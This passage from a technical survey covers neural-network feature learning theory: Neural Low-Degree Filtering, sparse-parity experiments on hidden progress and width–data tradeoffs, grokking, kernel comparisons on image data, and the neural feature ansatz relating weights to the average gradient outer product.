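Dandi and colleagues prove that the count holds for two-level targets, with thresholds of about $d^{1+\varepsilon}$ for the directions and $d^{k\varepsilon}$ for h. Their theorem covers a network trained one layer at a time. The first layer takes a number of steps that grows as a power of log d, each on a fresh batch, with every neuron rescaled to length 1. The second layer takes a single large step, and ridge regression fits the last layer.

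In the second stage, the algorithm multiplies the gradient by the inverse covariance of the first layer's features. Without this preconditioning, it would need $d^{2k\varepsilon}$ samples, which in the example is a billion instead of 32,000.

The theorem also requires the polynomial P to have a degree-2 part, and g to have a linear part but no Hermite parts of degree 2 up to k. The main example uses tanh, which has a degree-3 part, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Dandi and colleagues consider the condition on g's higher-degree parts technical. It arises because they set all the weights $a_i$ to 1, and they say that random weights or more steps on the second layer could remove it. For more than two levels, they prove only that one step recovers the next nonlinear feature if the layers below have already recovered theirs perfectly.

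Their simulations drop most of these restrictions and use the tanh example with ordinary minibatch training. The kernel did no better than a constant predictor until it had about $d^2/2$ examples, and it never learned more than the quadratic part. The two-layer network started to learn near $d^{1.5}$ examples. The three-layer network started to learn at the same point, and its error fell below the lowest that a two-layer network can reach at that sample size. Training all three layers jointly by backpropagation gave similar results, and the overlaps with the true directions and with $h$ both rose near $d^{1.5}$. The dimensions were fairly low, so the rise was gradual, and the first-layer weights lay only partly in the relevant subspace.

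### Filtering, layer by layer

That theorem assumes a target with known levels. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* instead starts from the training procedure and makes no assumption about the target.

Train the layers in order, from first to last, and let the starting weights be very small, with each later layer much smaller than the one before. Let z(x) be the features that the current layer receives, so that z(x) = x for the first layer. The network's output stays near zero, so the error on each example is close to the label itself. The later layers are so small that they act as a fixed linear map, which passes a constant $a_i$ back to neuron i. A gradient step of size η then changes the neuron's weights by

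$$\eta\,a_i\,\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^n y_\mu\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot z_\mu)\,z_\mu \;\approx\; \eta\,a_i\,\big(c_0\,u + c_1\,C\,w_i\big),$$

where $\sigma'(t) \approx c_0 + c_1t$ for small t and

$$u = \frac1n\sum_\mu y_\mu z_\mu,\qquad C = \frac1n\sum_\mu y_\mu\,z_\mu z_\mu^T.$$

In the first layer, u and C are the two estimators found earlier in the first gradient step of a two-layer network. Repeated steps again amount to power iteration, with each neuron starting from its own random weights. Because the $a_i$ have random signs, the eigenvectors that grow are those with the largest absolute eigenvalues. The trained layer is roughly a random mixture of these eigenvectors.

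*Neural low-degree filtering*, or Neural LoFi, replaces training with this end result.

1. Subtract the mean from the labels, and compute u and C from the current features.
2. Keep u and the k eigenvectors of C with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and project the features onto them.
3. Multiply the projected features by a random matrix and apply σ. This *lift* produces the features for the next layer.
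4. Repeat for each layer, then fit a linear predictor on the last set of features.

The procedure needs no backpropagation.

The theorem behind it covers only the start of training. Let α be the initial length of a neuron's weight vector. Over about α/η steps, the u term moves the neuron by an amount of order α, the C term by order α², and everything else by at most order α³. So the proof identifies the right matrix, but during this period C changes the weights by a vanishing fraction of their size. The theorem does not cover the strong filtering that the algorithm copies, which takes much longer.

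The theorem also requires a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU used in the experiments. If the activation is odd, like tanh, then $c_1 = 0$ and C drops out.

The paper gives a second argument for ignoring the higher-order terms, which does not require tiny later layers. It assumes, as an ansatz, that at every layer a random neuron's squared correlation with the degree-k part of the label falls as $m^{-k}$, as it does for Gaussian inputs but with an effective number of degrees of freedom m in place of d. On image data, the measured correlations fell as k rose from 1 to 8, both for the raw input and for three successive layers of features.

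That the whole procedure is a useful stand-in for training a deep network is, in the paper's own terms, a hypothesis.

### From degree 4 to degree 2

Suppose the label is $y = q_1q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are uncorrelated quadratic functions of all $d$ input coordinates, with random coefficients and variance 1. The label has degree 4 in the input, so in 100 dimensions a rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of 4.4 million examples to learn it, which is the number of independent quartic terms.

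If Neural LoFi starts with a random lift wide enough to contain all 5,050 quadratic functions of the input, each direction v in the feature space corresponds to a function φ(x) = v · z(x), and $v^TCv$ is the average of yφ² over the data. The leading eigenvectors of C therefore give the functions whose squares correlate most strongly with the label. For large d, $q_1$ and $q_2$ behave like independent standard normal variables, which gives the following averages.

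| Function φ, variance 1 | Average of yφ² |
|---|---|
| $(q_1+q_2)/\sqrt2$ | 1 |
| $(q_1-q_2)/\sqrt2$ | −1 |
| A quadratic uncorrelated with $q_1$ and $q_2$ | about 0 |

The two leading eigenvectors span the same space as $q_1$ and $q_2$. After the projection, the label is a degree-2 function of two numbers, which the next lift and a linear fit can learn from few examples. Most of the data is needed to separate two eigenvalues of size 1 from the noise in a matrix over 5,050 quadratic functions. This takes on the order of 5,050 examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly a thousand times fewer than the kernel needs.

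The model in the paper has $d^\varepsilon$ hidden quadratic features. A random quadratic function combines them, and a nonlinear function $g$ is applied to the result. The signal for each feature is weaker by a factor of $d^{\varepsilon/2}$, which raises the number of examples needed to about $d^{2+\varepsilon}$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, that is about 32 million examples, while a kernel method needs about $d^4$, or a trillion, to beat a constant prediction.

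The paper proves that the matrix C approaches its ideal form along the hidden features at this rate when ε is below 1/2. The simulations used ε = 1/2 in 80 to 140 dimensions, with up to 50,000 random features in the first lift. The error dropped and the overlap with the hidden features rose near $n = d^{2.5}$ examples, which is 100,000 for d = 100.

Recursive feature machines take their directions from the AGOP of a fitted predictor instead. For a quadratic target that depends on a few directions, the paper proves that almost none of the AGOP's weight lies in the relevant subspace until the number of examples is close to d². Neural LoFi finds the subspace from slightly more than d log d examples. In 1,000 dimensions, d log d is about 7,000, while d² is a million. The fitted predictor contains nearly the same matrix that Neural LoFi uses, and Neural LoFi's advantage comes from keeping only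 that matrix's leading eigenvectors, so an AGOP truncated the same way might also succeed.

### Animals and vehicles

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* compares several methods at telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, each with 3,072 pixel values. The paper forms these two groups from the dataset's ten classes.

With fully connected layers of width 5,000 and 10,000, Neural LoFi had a lower test error than ridge regression on the pixels or three layers of random features. Its error was usually lowest at an intermediate number of retained eigenvectors. This number grew or stayed the same as the training set grew from 5,000 to 50,000 images, which fits the idea that weaker directions become distinguishable from noise with more data. The number of eigenvectors is an extra setting that the baselines lack, and it was tuned by grid search.

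The comparison of Neural LoFi with gradient descent used 100 to 50,000 training images, fully connected and convolutional networks, and 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 gradient steps. Test errors were roughly between 5% and 30%. Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent when there were few training images or when gradient descent took few steps. With enough images and steps, gradient descent had lower test error. Its learning rate was set by a fixed rule and not tuned for each setting, which may partly explain its weaker results on small training sets.

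Error rates alone do not show that the two methods find the same features, so *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* also compares the features directly. A network with four hidden layers was trained one layer at a time, for 200 steps each. The comparison takes the eight strongest directions in each layer's weight matrix and measures how far the features along them lie within the span of the Neural LoFi features. This share rose in each layer while that layer was training, then stayed level. It remained far from complete, as the plot's axis is marked only up to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means full containment.

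A third test measured how many images the method needs to find each eigenvector. An eigenvector should become detectable when its correlation with the label exceeds a noise level that depends on the number of competing directions. The paper used the full data set to compute the threshold number of images for each leading eigenvector, then reran the method on random subsets. The overlaps with the full-data eigenvectors rose near the predicted sizes and in the predicted order. The paper treats the thresholds as a guide to scaling, not as exact values. Because the subsets are drawn from the full data set, each overlap must reach 1 at the full size, so the informative result is the subset size at which each overlap starts to rise.

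In the convolutional version, diagonalising the label-weighted matrix of pixel patches gave first a colour-sensitive filter, then contrast and edge-like filters similar to those that trained networks learn.

### Where ordinary training departs

The approximation describes layers that train one after another from tiny weights. In the paper, when all four hidden layers were trained jointly, they no longer learned in a clear sequence. Each layer's features changed while the layers below were still changing, which the algorithm does not model.

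Neural LoFi also never revises a layer after learning it. In ordinary training, the error shrinks as the network fits part of the label, and corrections passed back from later layers change the earlier ones. The paper attributes gradient descent's better performance in long training runs to this kind of refinement, and lists backward correction and repeated passes over the data as future extensions.

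Because it is restricted to second order, filtering the raw input also cannot find the direction behind the label z³ − 3z, although two gradient steps on the same batch can. Higher-degree versions of the filter would need the leading components of tensors, which can be much harder to compute than those of matrices.

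## Controlled experiments on sparse parities

A filter that stops at degree 2 also detects nothing in a sparse parity of three or more coordinates, where each of the d inputs is +1 or −1 at random and the label is the product of k hidden ones. Suppose the label is $x_1x_2x_3$ and a learner guesses $x_1x_2x_4$. The product of the two is $x_3x_4$, which averages zero, so the guess is right exactly half of the time, the same as a guess that shares no coordinates with the label. Every wrong subset has zero correlation with the label, so a learner that tests subsets one by one gets no indication that a guess is close.

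This makes parities a clear test of feature learning. The experimenter knows the relevant coordinates and can set the difficulty through d and k, and a network can't beat chance by finding only some of those coordinates. A few dozen examples are enough to determine them, but according to the statistical query bounds described earlier, gradient-like methods need about $d^k$ operations to find them.

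### Fifteen networks on one task

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports the founding experiment. It used parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30 input bits, with new examples at every training step. The 15 network configurations included two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with oscillating activations such as a sine, and a network that multiplies k linear functions of the input. The experiment combined these with three loss functions, three kinds of random initialization and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024.

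Every combination learned the parity, meaning that with the best of four learning rates, at least 20% of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. This criterion was lenient, but with large enough batches nearly all runs succeeded. The hardest case, 4 bits out of 30, has 27,405 possible subsets, and nothing in the networks or their starting weights favoured sparse solutions.

Two kinds of network were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16: two-layer networks with only k neurons, the minimum that can represent the parity, and a small transformer (the attention-based architecture behind language models). The transformer also needed the Adam optimiser. With plain SGD, it learned only a few small instances.

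Gaussian elimination learns noiseless parities from about as many examples as there are input bits, but it fails when labels are noisy. To check that the networks were not imitating it, Barak and colleagues flipped labels at random. A 100-neuron ReLU network still learned a 3-bit parity among 50 bits when 49% of the labels were wrong. The label's correlation with the true parity is then only 0.02, so averaging out the noise takes about 2,500 times as many examples.

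In most configurations, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. In wide networks with the activation $z^k$, the error instead fell steadily from the start.

### Evidence against random search

A flat loss followed by sudden success could mean that SGD searches at random until it finds the right subset. Random guessing would also take about $d^k$ attempts, so the running time alone cannot show whether this is happening, but several observations by Barak and colleagues can.

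- **No lucky early successes.** Under random guessing, the likeliest moment of success is the first attempt, and the probability declines from there. In a million training runs, none finished much sooner than the typical run.
- **The starting weights set the time.** Runs that shared a random start but saw different examples had very similar loss curves. Runs with different starts did not.
- **Width does not act like extra guesses.** If each neuron searched independently, a network with r neurons would finish about r times sooner. With 3-bit parities among 30, 40 and 50 bits and up to 3 million neurons, the time levelled off instead. Extra neurons mainly removed the slowest runs.

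### The Fourier gap

A neuron is not a guess at one subset. It responds to many coordinates at once, so its output correlates slightly with a great many products of coordinates. Barak and colleagues work out what this means for a ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. With the correlation loss, the gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of

$$y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\Big[\textstyle\sum_j x_j > 0\Big].$$

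If coordinate i is relevant, $x_i$ occurs twice in $y\,x_i$ and cancels because $x_i^2 = 1$, leaving a product of k − 1 coordinates. If i is irrelevant, $y\,x_i$ is a product of k + 1 coordinates. The neuron is active when most coordinates are +1, which correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the relevant weights have larger gradients. The difference is called the *Fourier gap* because products of coordinates are the Fourier basis for functions of ±1 inputs.

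The exact formula for the majority function gives the following gradient sizes for 31 coordinates. The last column is the number of examples $n$ at which the sampling noise in one gradient coordinate, about $0.7/\sqrt n$, equals the gap.

| k | Gradient, relevant weight | Gradient, irrelevant weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | about 100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | about 100,000 |

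In general the gap is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, so about $d^{k-1}$ examples are enough to detect it. Online SGD has the same rate on a link function with information exponent k. When k is odd, the neuron needs a bias, because the majority function has no correlation with products of an even number of coordinates.

During training, a network updates its weights a little at every step rather than first averaging over enough examples. As long as the weights stay close to their initial values, the signal in each one adds up faster than the noise, as in the analysis of online SGD, so the relevant weights eventually become larger than the others. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This *hidden progress measure* rose clearly faster than it did on random labels, even while loss and accuracy were flat. The loss began to fall only once the relevant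 weights had outgrown all the others.

They prove that such a plateau must occur for the network that multiplies k linear functions, provided each function reads its own block of coordinates and each block contains one relevant coordinate. If k is at least 3, the error under gradient flow is above 49% for a fraction of the training time that tends to 1 as d grows.

Barak and colleagues' theorem for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks requires even k, starting weights of ±1 and batches of order $d^k$, which are large enough to reveal the relevant coordinates in a single step. Their experiments were broader and worked even with one example per step. To see whether the mechanism extends to ordinary random weights, they computed the gradients exactly for 15 coordinates by summing over all 32,768 inputs. For Gaussian and uniform starting weights, the gap between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant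 coordinates was often comparable to the gap for equal weights. For a neuron with a sine activation, the gap also grew during training, which the theory does not explain.

The same experiments include a case where training all layers together succeeds but training one layer at a time, the procedure used in several proofs for deeper networks, fails. With the activation $z^2$, the gradient of a first-layer neuron trained by itself depends only on averages of the label times a quadratic function of the input, and these averages are zero for any parity of more than two bits. When all layers are trained together, the later layers multiply more input coordinates into that gradient. Three-layer networks with this activation learned parities of up to 4 bits among 30 in all ten runs.

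### Measured exponents, and where they get worse

For selected networks, Barak and colleagues measured the median number of steps over 1,000 runs, with 10 to 40 coordinates (d) and parities of 2 to 8 bits (k). At small d, the number of steps followed a power law $d^{\alpha k}$, where α is a small constant that depends on the network. The exponent grows in proportion to k, which agrees with the theory.

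The power law did not hold as $d$ increased. The curves bent upwards and the exponent grew, so a fit to small instances underestimates the training time for large ones. Barak and colleagues suspect that the constant learning rate is the cause. The Fourier gap is a property of the initial weights, and noisy steps move the weights away from them before the signal has built up. The analysis of online SGD is consistent with this explanation, because its step size has to shrink roughly as $d^{-k/2}$. For $k = 3$, going from 10 coordinates to 40 would require steps eight times smaller.

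*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a flexible formula to the performance of a network trained for one pass on 4-bit parities among 40 bits. The fit extrapolated well only when the formula had a separate parameter for how sharply the performance curve bends.

### Width, data, compute and luck

When every step uses new examples, training time and data are the same resource. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, separated them by training on fixed data sets. Their lower bound treats the number of weights r, the number of steps T, the number of examples n and the success probability δ as interchangeable. Up to logarithms, gradient descent whose gradients carry adversarial errors of the size of sampling noise can learn every k-bit parity with probability above δ only if

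$$r\,T\,n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\delta}{2}\binom dk.$$

The bound requires fewer resources if a small success probability δ is acceptable. At sizes that are easy to run, the bound is very loose. With 50 coordinates and k = 3, its right-hand side is at most 9,800, which 10 neurons and 100 examples exceed after one step. The experiments therefore test whether one resource can replace another, not the bound itself.

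Edelman and colleagues propose that the network searches over neurons. Each neuron starts with s randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. With probability about $(s/d)^k$, the s coordinates include all k relevant ones, and for such a neuron the problem has s dimensions instead of d. They prove that a width of order $(d/s)^k$ then suffices, with a number of examples proportional to $(s/k)^{k-1}d^2$ up to logarithms, when k is even and s is large enough. For k = 4, reducing s tenfold raises this width by a factor of 10,000 and cuts the number of examples by a factor of 1,000.

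They then ran about 200,000 training runs with 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to a million examples, starting from either standard dense weights or sparse ones. Wide networks succeeded on data sets where narrow ones failed, and did so with far fewer than $d^k$ examples. More width never hurt, even though it gives the network more capacity to memorise. Sparse starting weights helped further, and two nonzero weights per neuron worked best.

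In narrow networks, a larger data set sometimes lowered the success rate and lengthened training. The effect disappeared at larger widths.

The amount of data explains why these results differ from those of Barak and colleagues, who found that extra width stops saving time. They had unlimited fresh data, so a typical neuron could eventually average out its noise. With a small fixed data set, only neurons with a favourable start have a strong enough signal, and a wider network is more likely to contain some.

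### A width that counts different neurons only once

Many neurons that compute nearly the same function do not add much to a search. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, therefore replace the number of neurons with an *effective width* R. This is the smallest number of functions whose linear combinations approximate every neuron's output to within a set tolerance. They predict that learning a k-bit parity from N examples requires

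$$N R \approx d^{\,k-1},$$

up to logarithms and factors that depend on k.

A construction with neurons that each read only s coordinates shows where this tradeoff between neurons and examples comes from. The gradient signal in such a neuron is about $s^{-(k-1)/2}$, which takes $s^{k-1}$ examples to detect. The gradient for one relevant coordinate depends on the k − 1 others, so some neuron must read all of them, and covering every possible choice takes about $(d/s)^{k-1}$ neurons. The number of neurons times the number of examples is therefore about $d^{k-1}$ for any s. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, ten neurons with 100,000 examples give the same product as 1,000 neurons with 1,000 examples. Edelman and colleagues' bound has the same form, because m neurons have about md weights, and dividing the bound's $d^k$ by d leaves $d^{k-1}$.

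The lower bound is proved for gradients with adversarial errors, and for neurons whose negative weights have been replaced by their absolute values. It is an assumption that these errors can be treated as sampling noise and that training steps can stand in for examples. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained networks on 3-bit parities among d = 5, 7, 9 and 11 bits and summed the effective width over all steps until the network was accurate. This total should grow as d², and dividing it by d² brought the results for the four sizes roughly into agreement.

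The experiment covers only 5 to 11 bits, though. Over that range, d² grows 4.8-fold and d³ grows 10.6-fold, which is enough to distinguish quadratic from cubic growth but not to reveal the kind of bend that Barak and colleagues saw at larger sizes. The method also gives only an upper bound on the effective width.

With 10 bits, the time needed to fit the training set kept falling as effective width grew, roughly in inverse proportion, but the time needed to reach high test accuracy fell and then rose. Singh and colleagues suspect that the second layer of a very wide network fits the training labels so quickly that little error remains to train the first layer.

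### Grokking on small data sets

When data are scarce, parities reliably show grokking, the late drop in test error described earlier. Barak and colleagues trained a 100-neuron network repeatedly on fixed data sets with weight decay. With plenty of examples, training and test error fell together. With too few, the network never learned the rule, and with an intermediate number, it grokked. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of examples needed, but training failed when the decay was too strong.

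*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes the early solution as dense and specific to the sample, because it relies on accidental patterns in many coordinates. In 2023, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla traced the later jump in test accuracy to a small group of neurons whose weights grow rapidly.

Grokking is often described as a switch from lazy training to feature learning. If the switch were abrupt, the hidden layers should hardly improve before test accuracy rises. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Speeds of Learning*, training fully connected networks and transformers on parities of 3 bits out of 40 and on two algebraic tasks. They projected the last hidden layer's activations onto random directions and recorded the smallest number of directions that still let a linear classifier separate the classes. A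 smaller number means better features.

This number fell gradually throughout training. Across tasks and architectures, 20–80% of the total decrease on training inputs, and 5–50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, the output layer's updates favoured the training examples over new ones. The result extends the evidence of hidden progress from single weights to whole representations. The evidence is weaker at the low end of the range, where only 5% of the improvement on test inputs came early.

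### A phase diagram for data and noise

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained 512 ReLU neurons on the parity of 4 out of 35 input bits, using gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. They mapped the final test error against the number of examples and the noise level, and found a sharp boundary between failure and success. At a suitable noise level, the network learned nothing from 100 examples but learned the parity from 1,000, while a rotation-invariant kernel would need on the order of 50,000. A moderate amount of noise lowered the number of examples needed.

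After the transition, only 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the label, and those had much larger weights on the four relevant coordinates than on the rest. The other neurons stayed close to their random initialization.

The paper's theory describes the distribution of weights that this noisy training reaches in the long run, so it doesn't predict how long the search takes. In its simplest form, the theory replaces the influence of the other neurons on each neuron with an average. This version predicts roughly where learning begins, but its predicted error then falls much too slowly. The averaging treats all neurons alike, so it omits the competition described earlier, in which neurons with a slight lead fit the label and leave less error for the rest.

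Göring and colleagues fix this by giving each input coordinate its own typical weight size, which the theory adjusts to the data. The corrected theory closely matches both the boundary and the error beyond it. The fix suits parities well because their relevant directions are coordinate axes. It should help less when the target depends on a mixture of many coordinates.

### Fully connected networks and transformers

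The most recent comparison of architectures uses parities that are not sparse. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) made half of the d bits relevant, which gives 12,870 possible subsets for d = 16 and about 705,000 for d = 22. Paren trained a three-layer fully connected network and a three-block transformer, both with variants of Adam, for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 examples.

The fully connected network improved steadily with more data. It reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and of up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples but got worse with more examples. When every batch contained new examples, it failed beyond 10 bits. The table gives its accuracy on 18 bits, where 50% is chance. In the right-hand columns, the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the data set, so each example appears about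 320 times.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | Scaled steps: training | Scaled steps: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples and the fixed budget, the transformer cannot fit even its training set, so it fails because optimisation is too slow rather than because it generalises poorly. With ten times as many steps, it learns the parity perfectly. Some slowdown remains on harder instances. At 22 bits, training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 examples but 77% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. Test accuracy was still higher with the larger set. Training on a tenth of the data for most of the run, then on the full set for the last 10% of steps, also helped.

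The earlier result on reusing examples does not explain why repetition helps here, because transforming a label that takes only two values does not help. Paren suggests that more varied examples make the gradients noisier relative to their signal, but has not measured this.

Paren also flipped some of the training labels. The transformer coped better with this noise, while the fully connected network tended to memorise the wrong labels. The fully connected network coped better with long parities. But the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and, unlike the fully connected network, used dropout and weight decay. Either difference could explain part of its tolerance to noise, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

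## Experiments and measurements on real data

Unlike with sparse parities, researchers don't know the relevant directions in real data, so they can't check the neurons against them and have to test the theory indirectly. Some alter the data in ways that should hurt kernels more than networks, and others inspect trained networks for signs that the weights concentrate on certain directions.

### Noise in the fine detail of images

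Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues ran a test of the first kind to accompany their spiked-covariate theorem, which predicts that a kernel does well when the label depends on the directions in which the inputs vary most. Images seem to fit this description because low spatial frequencies, the broad patterns of light and dark, account for most of the variation between images and largely determine what an image shows. Noise in the fine detail spreads the variance over many irrelevant directions, so it should hurt a kernel more than a network.

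Ghorbani and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 grey images of clothing in 10 classes, with 784 pixels each. They added noise to the high frequencies of the training and test images, then compared a two-layer network of 4,096 neurons with tangent features of the same width, random features with 321,126 neurons, infinitely wide versions of both feature models, and linear and quadratic fits to the pixels. The network and the two finite feature models each have about 3.2 million trainable weights.

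On clean images, every method except the linear fit had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernels and the fixed-feature models lost accuracy quickly. The network also lost accuracy, but it remained much more accurate than they were.

A general quadratic function of 784 pixels has 307,720 quadratic terms, so 60,000 images are too few for a kernel to learn one if all the pixels vary equally. If the images varied in only 20 directions, there would be 210 quadratic terms and 8,855 quartic ones, and 60,000 images would be plenty to learn either kind of function.

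Ghorbani and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the fine detail and replacing the broad patterns with Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance. The images still varied most along the same directions, but those directions no longer contained information about the label. On Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks with two or three layers again lost less accuracy than their tangent kernels. A small convolutional network did the same on CIFAR-10.

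Both results agree with the theory, but they concern only accuracy and do not show where the first-layer weights pointed. Ghorbani and colleagues also call their model highly stylised, because the low-dimensional structure of real images is probably nonlinear.

### Networks against kernels on ordinary images

On unaltered images, the performance gap between neural networks and kernels depends on the architecture. It is often small for fully connected networks, and several studies replaced such networks with kernels and lost little performance. Ghorbani and colleagues cite two studies that found a larger gap for convolutional networks.

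In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. The kernel classified about 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, roughly 6 percentage points below the corresponding finite network trained without aids such as batch normalisation. Later that year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached 89% with a related kernel by preprocessing the images and building in tolerance to small shifts. In 2023, Ben Adlam and colleagues reached 91.2%, then a record for a pure kernel method, after enlarging the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images. Standard convolutional networks exceed 95%.

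These figures show that features learned from the labels help on images, but they are weak evidence about whether the labels depend on a few input directions. The lower bounds for rotation-invariant kernels do not apply to convolutional ones. The best networks and the best kernels also differ in data augmentation and training methods, which affect accuracy.

### What the weights amplify and what the output depends on

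A more direct test compares a trained layer's weights with the average gradient outer product (AGOP), which appeared earlier as a way to extract directions from a kernel predictor. For a predictor f and n training inputs,

$$\mathrm{AGOP} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^T.$$

For a unit vector v, $v^T\,\mathrm{AGOP}\,v$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves along v. If the label depends on a few directions, the AGOP of an accurate predictor reveals them, whatever the type of model.

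The weights give a second matrix. If W is a layer's weight matrix, then $v^TW^TWv = \|Wv\|^2$ measures how strongly the layer amplifies a change along v. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, call $W^TW$ the *neural feature matrix*. They proposed the *neural feature ansatz*, which in its general form is

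$$W^TW \;\propto\; (\mathrm{AGOP})^s \quad\text{for some power } s > 0.$$

For deeper layers, the ansatz uses gradients with respect to the layer's own input. According to the ansatz, each layer amplifies the directions that most affect the output. The 2022 preprint sets the power s to 1, and later work allows other values.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They trained fully connected networks on four yes/no tasks and measured the correlation between the entries of the two matrices for the first layer. The correlation was 0.993 for a five o'clock shadow, 0.970 for a necktie, 0.998 for smiling and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. They also trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 121 tables of data, where the median correlation was above 0.85. The version published in *Science* in 2024, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks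 and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, adds convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer language models.

The AGOP also showed that networks used features the experimenters did not expect. One network detected whether people in photographs wore lipstick, with 90.8% accuracy. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. The AGOP had its largest values around the eyes, and replacing the eyes lowered accuracy by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance.

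### How much the correlation proves

Some of the correlation is built in. The output depends on the layer's input h only through Wh, so by the chain rule

$$\mathrm{AGOP} = W^TG\,W,$$

where G is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to Wh. The AGOP thus contains W on both sides, even before training. If G is proportional to the identity, the ansatz holds exactly with s = 1. If G is proportional to $WW^T$, the AGOP is proportional to $(W^TW)^2$, and the ansatz holds with s = 1/2.

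In the tabular experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reduced the influence of the initial weights by starting the first layer near zero and subtracting those weights before computing $W^TW$. The trained matrix correlated more strongly with the average gradient outer product (AGOP) than with the initial matrix, so training produced some of the agreement. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) traces this agreement to an alignment that develops between the weights and the gradients at the layer's output, and proves that the alignment occurs with high probability in certain high-dimensional settings.

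The ansatz has a proof for linear networks, in which every layer is just a matrix. For two layers, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$ and the AGOP is $W_1^TW_2^TW_2W_1$. Gradient flow preserves the *balance* condition $W_2^TW_2 = W_1W_1^T$ if it holds at the start. Substituting it gives $\mathrm{AGOP} = (W_1^TW_1)^2$, so s = 1/2. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the argument to L layers and find

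$$W_1^TW_1 = (\mathrm{AGOP})^{1/L}.$$

In a five-layer linear network, a direction with 32 times as much weight as another in the AGOP has only twice as much in the first layer's matrix. This relation still holds in the limit if the layers start out of balance, as long as training uses weight decay.

Nonlinear networks can violate the ansatz for every power. Tansley and colleagues give the example of two ReLU neurons,

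$$f(x) = \max(0,x_1) + \max(0,x_2),$$

with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. The weight matrix is the identity, and so is $W^TW$. Both neurons are active on a quarter of the inputs, which makes the off-diagonal entries of the AGOP positive:

$$\mathrm{AGOP} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, so no power of it is proportional to the identity. The output is more sensitive along the bisector, where both neurons contribute, although the weights scale all directions equally. A wider network can compute the same function with weights that satisfy the ansatz.

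The example also shows a weakness in the measurements. The AGOP has diagonal entries of 1/2 and off-diagonal entries of 1/4, while the identity has 1 and 0, so the correlation between the entries of the two matrices is exactly 1. The correlation is also exactly 1 for a sum of 100 such neurons on 100 independent, symmetric inputs, even though the AGOP then has one eigenvalue 101 times as large as each of the others. Two matrices can therefore have a correlation of 0.99 and still differ greatly in which directions matter. When a single direction dominates both matrices, a high correlation also gives little information about the power s, because raising a rank-one matrix to a power only rescales it.

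### A relation that holds at the end of training

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an alternative from the fact that the gradient is zero when training has converged. Let λ be the strength of weight decay, $h_i$ the layer's input on example i, and $\ell_i$ the loss on that example. A zero gradient with respect to W means that

$$\lambda W + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial (Wh_i)}\,h_i^T = 0.$$

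Multiplying from the left by $W^T$ turns each derivative with respect to $Wh_i$ into one with respect to $h_i$, which gives

$$W^TW = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^T.$$

This equation is exact and has no exponent to choose. It applies to any weight matrix W that affects the output only through the product Wh. It uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output, which the ansatz uses, and pairs it with the layer's input.

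Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the networks fit the training data. The two sides of their equation generally correlated more strongly than the two sides of the neural feature ansatz. They also constructed training problems in which the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is nearly uncorrelated with $W^TW$ but their equation still holds.

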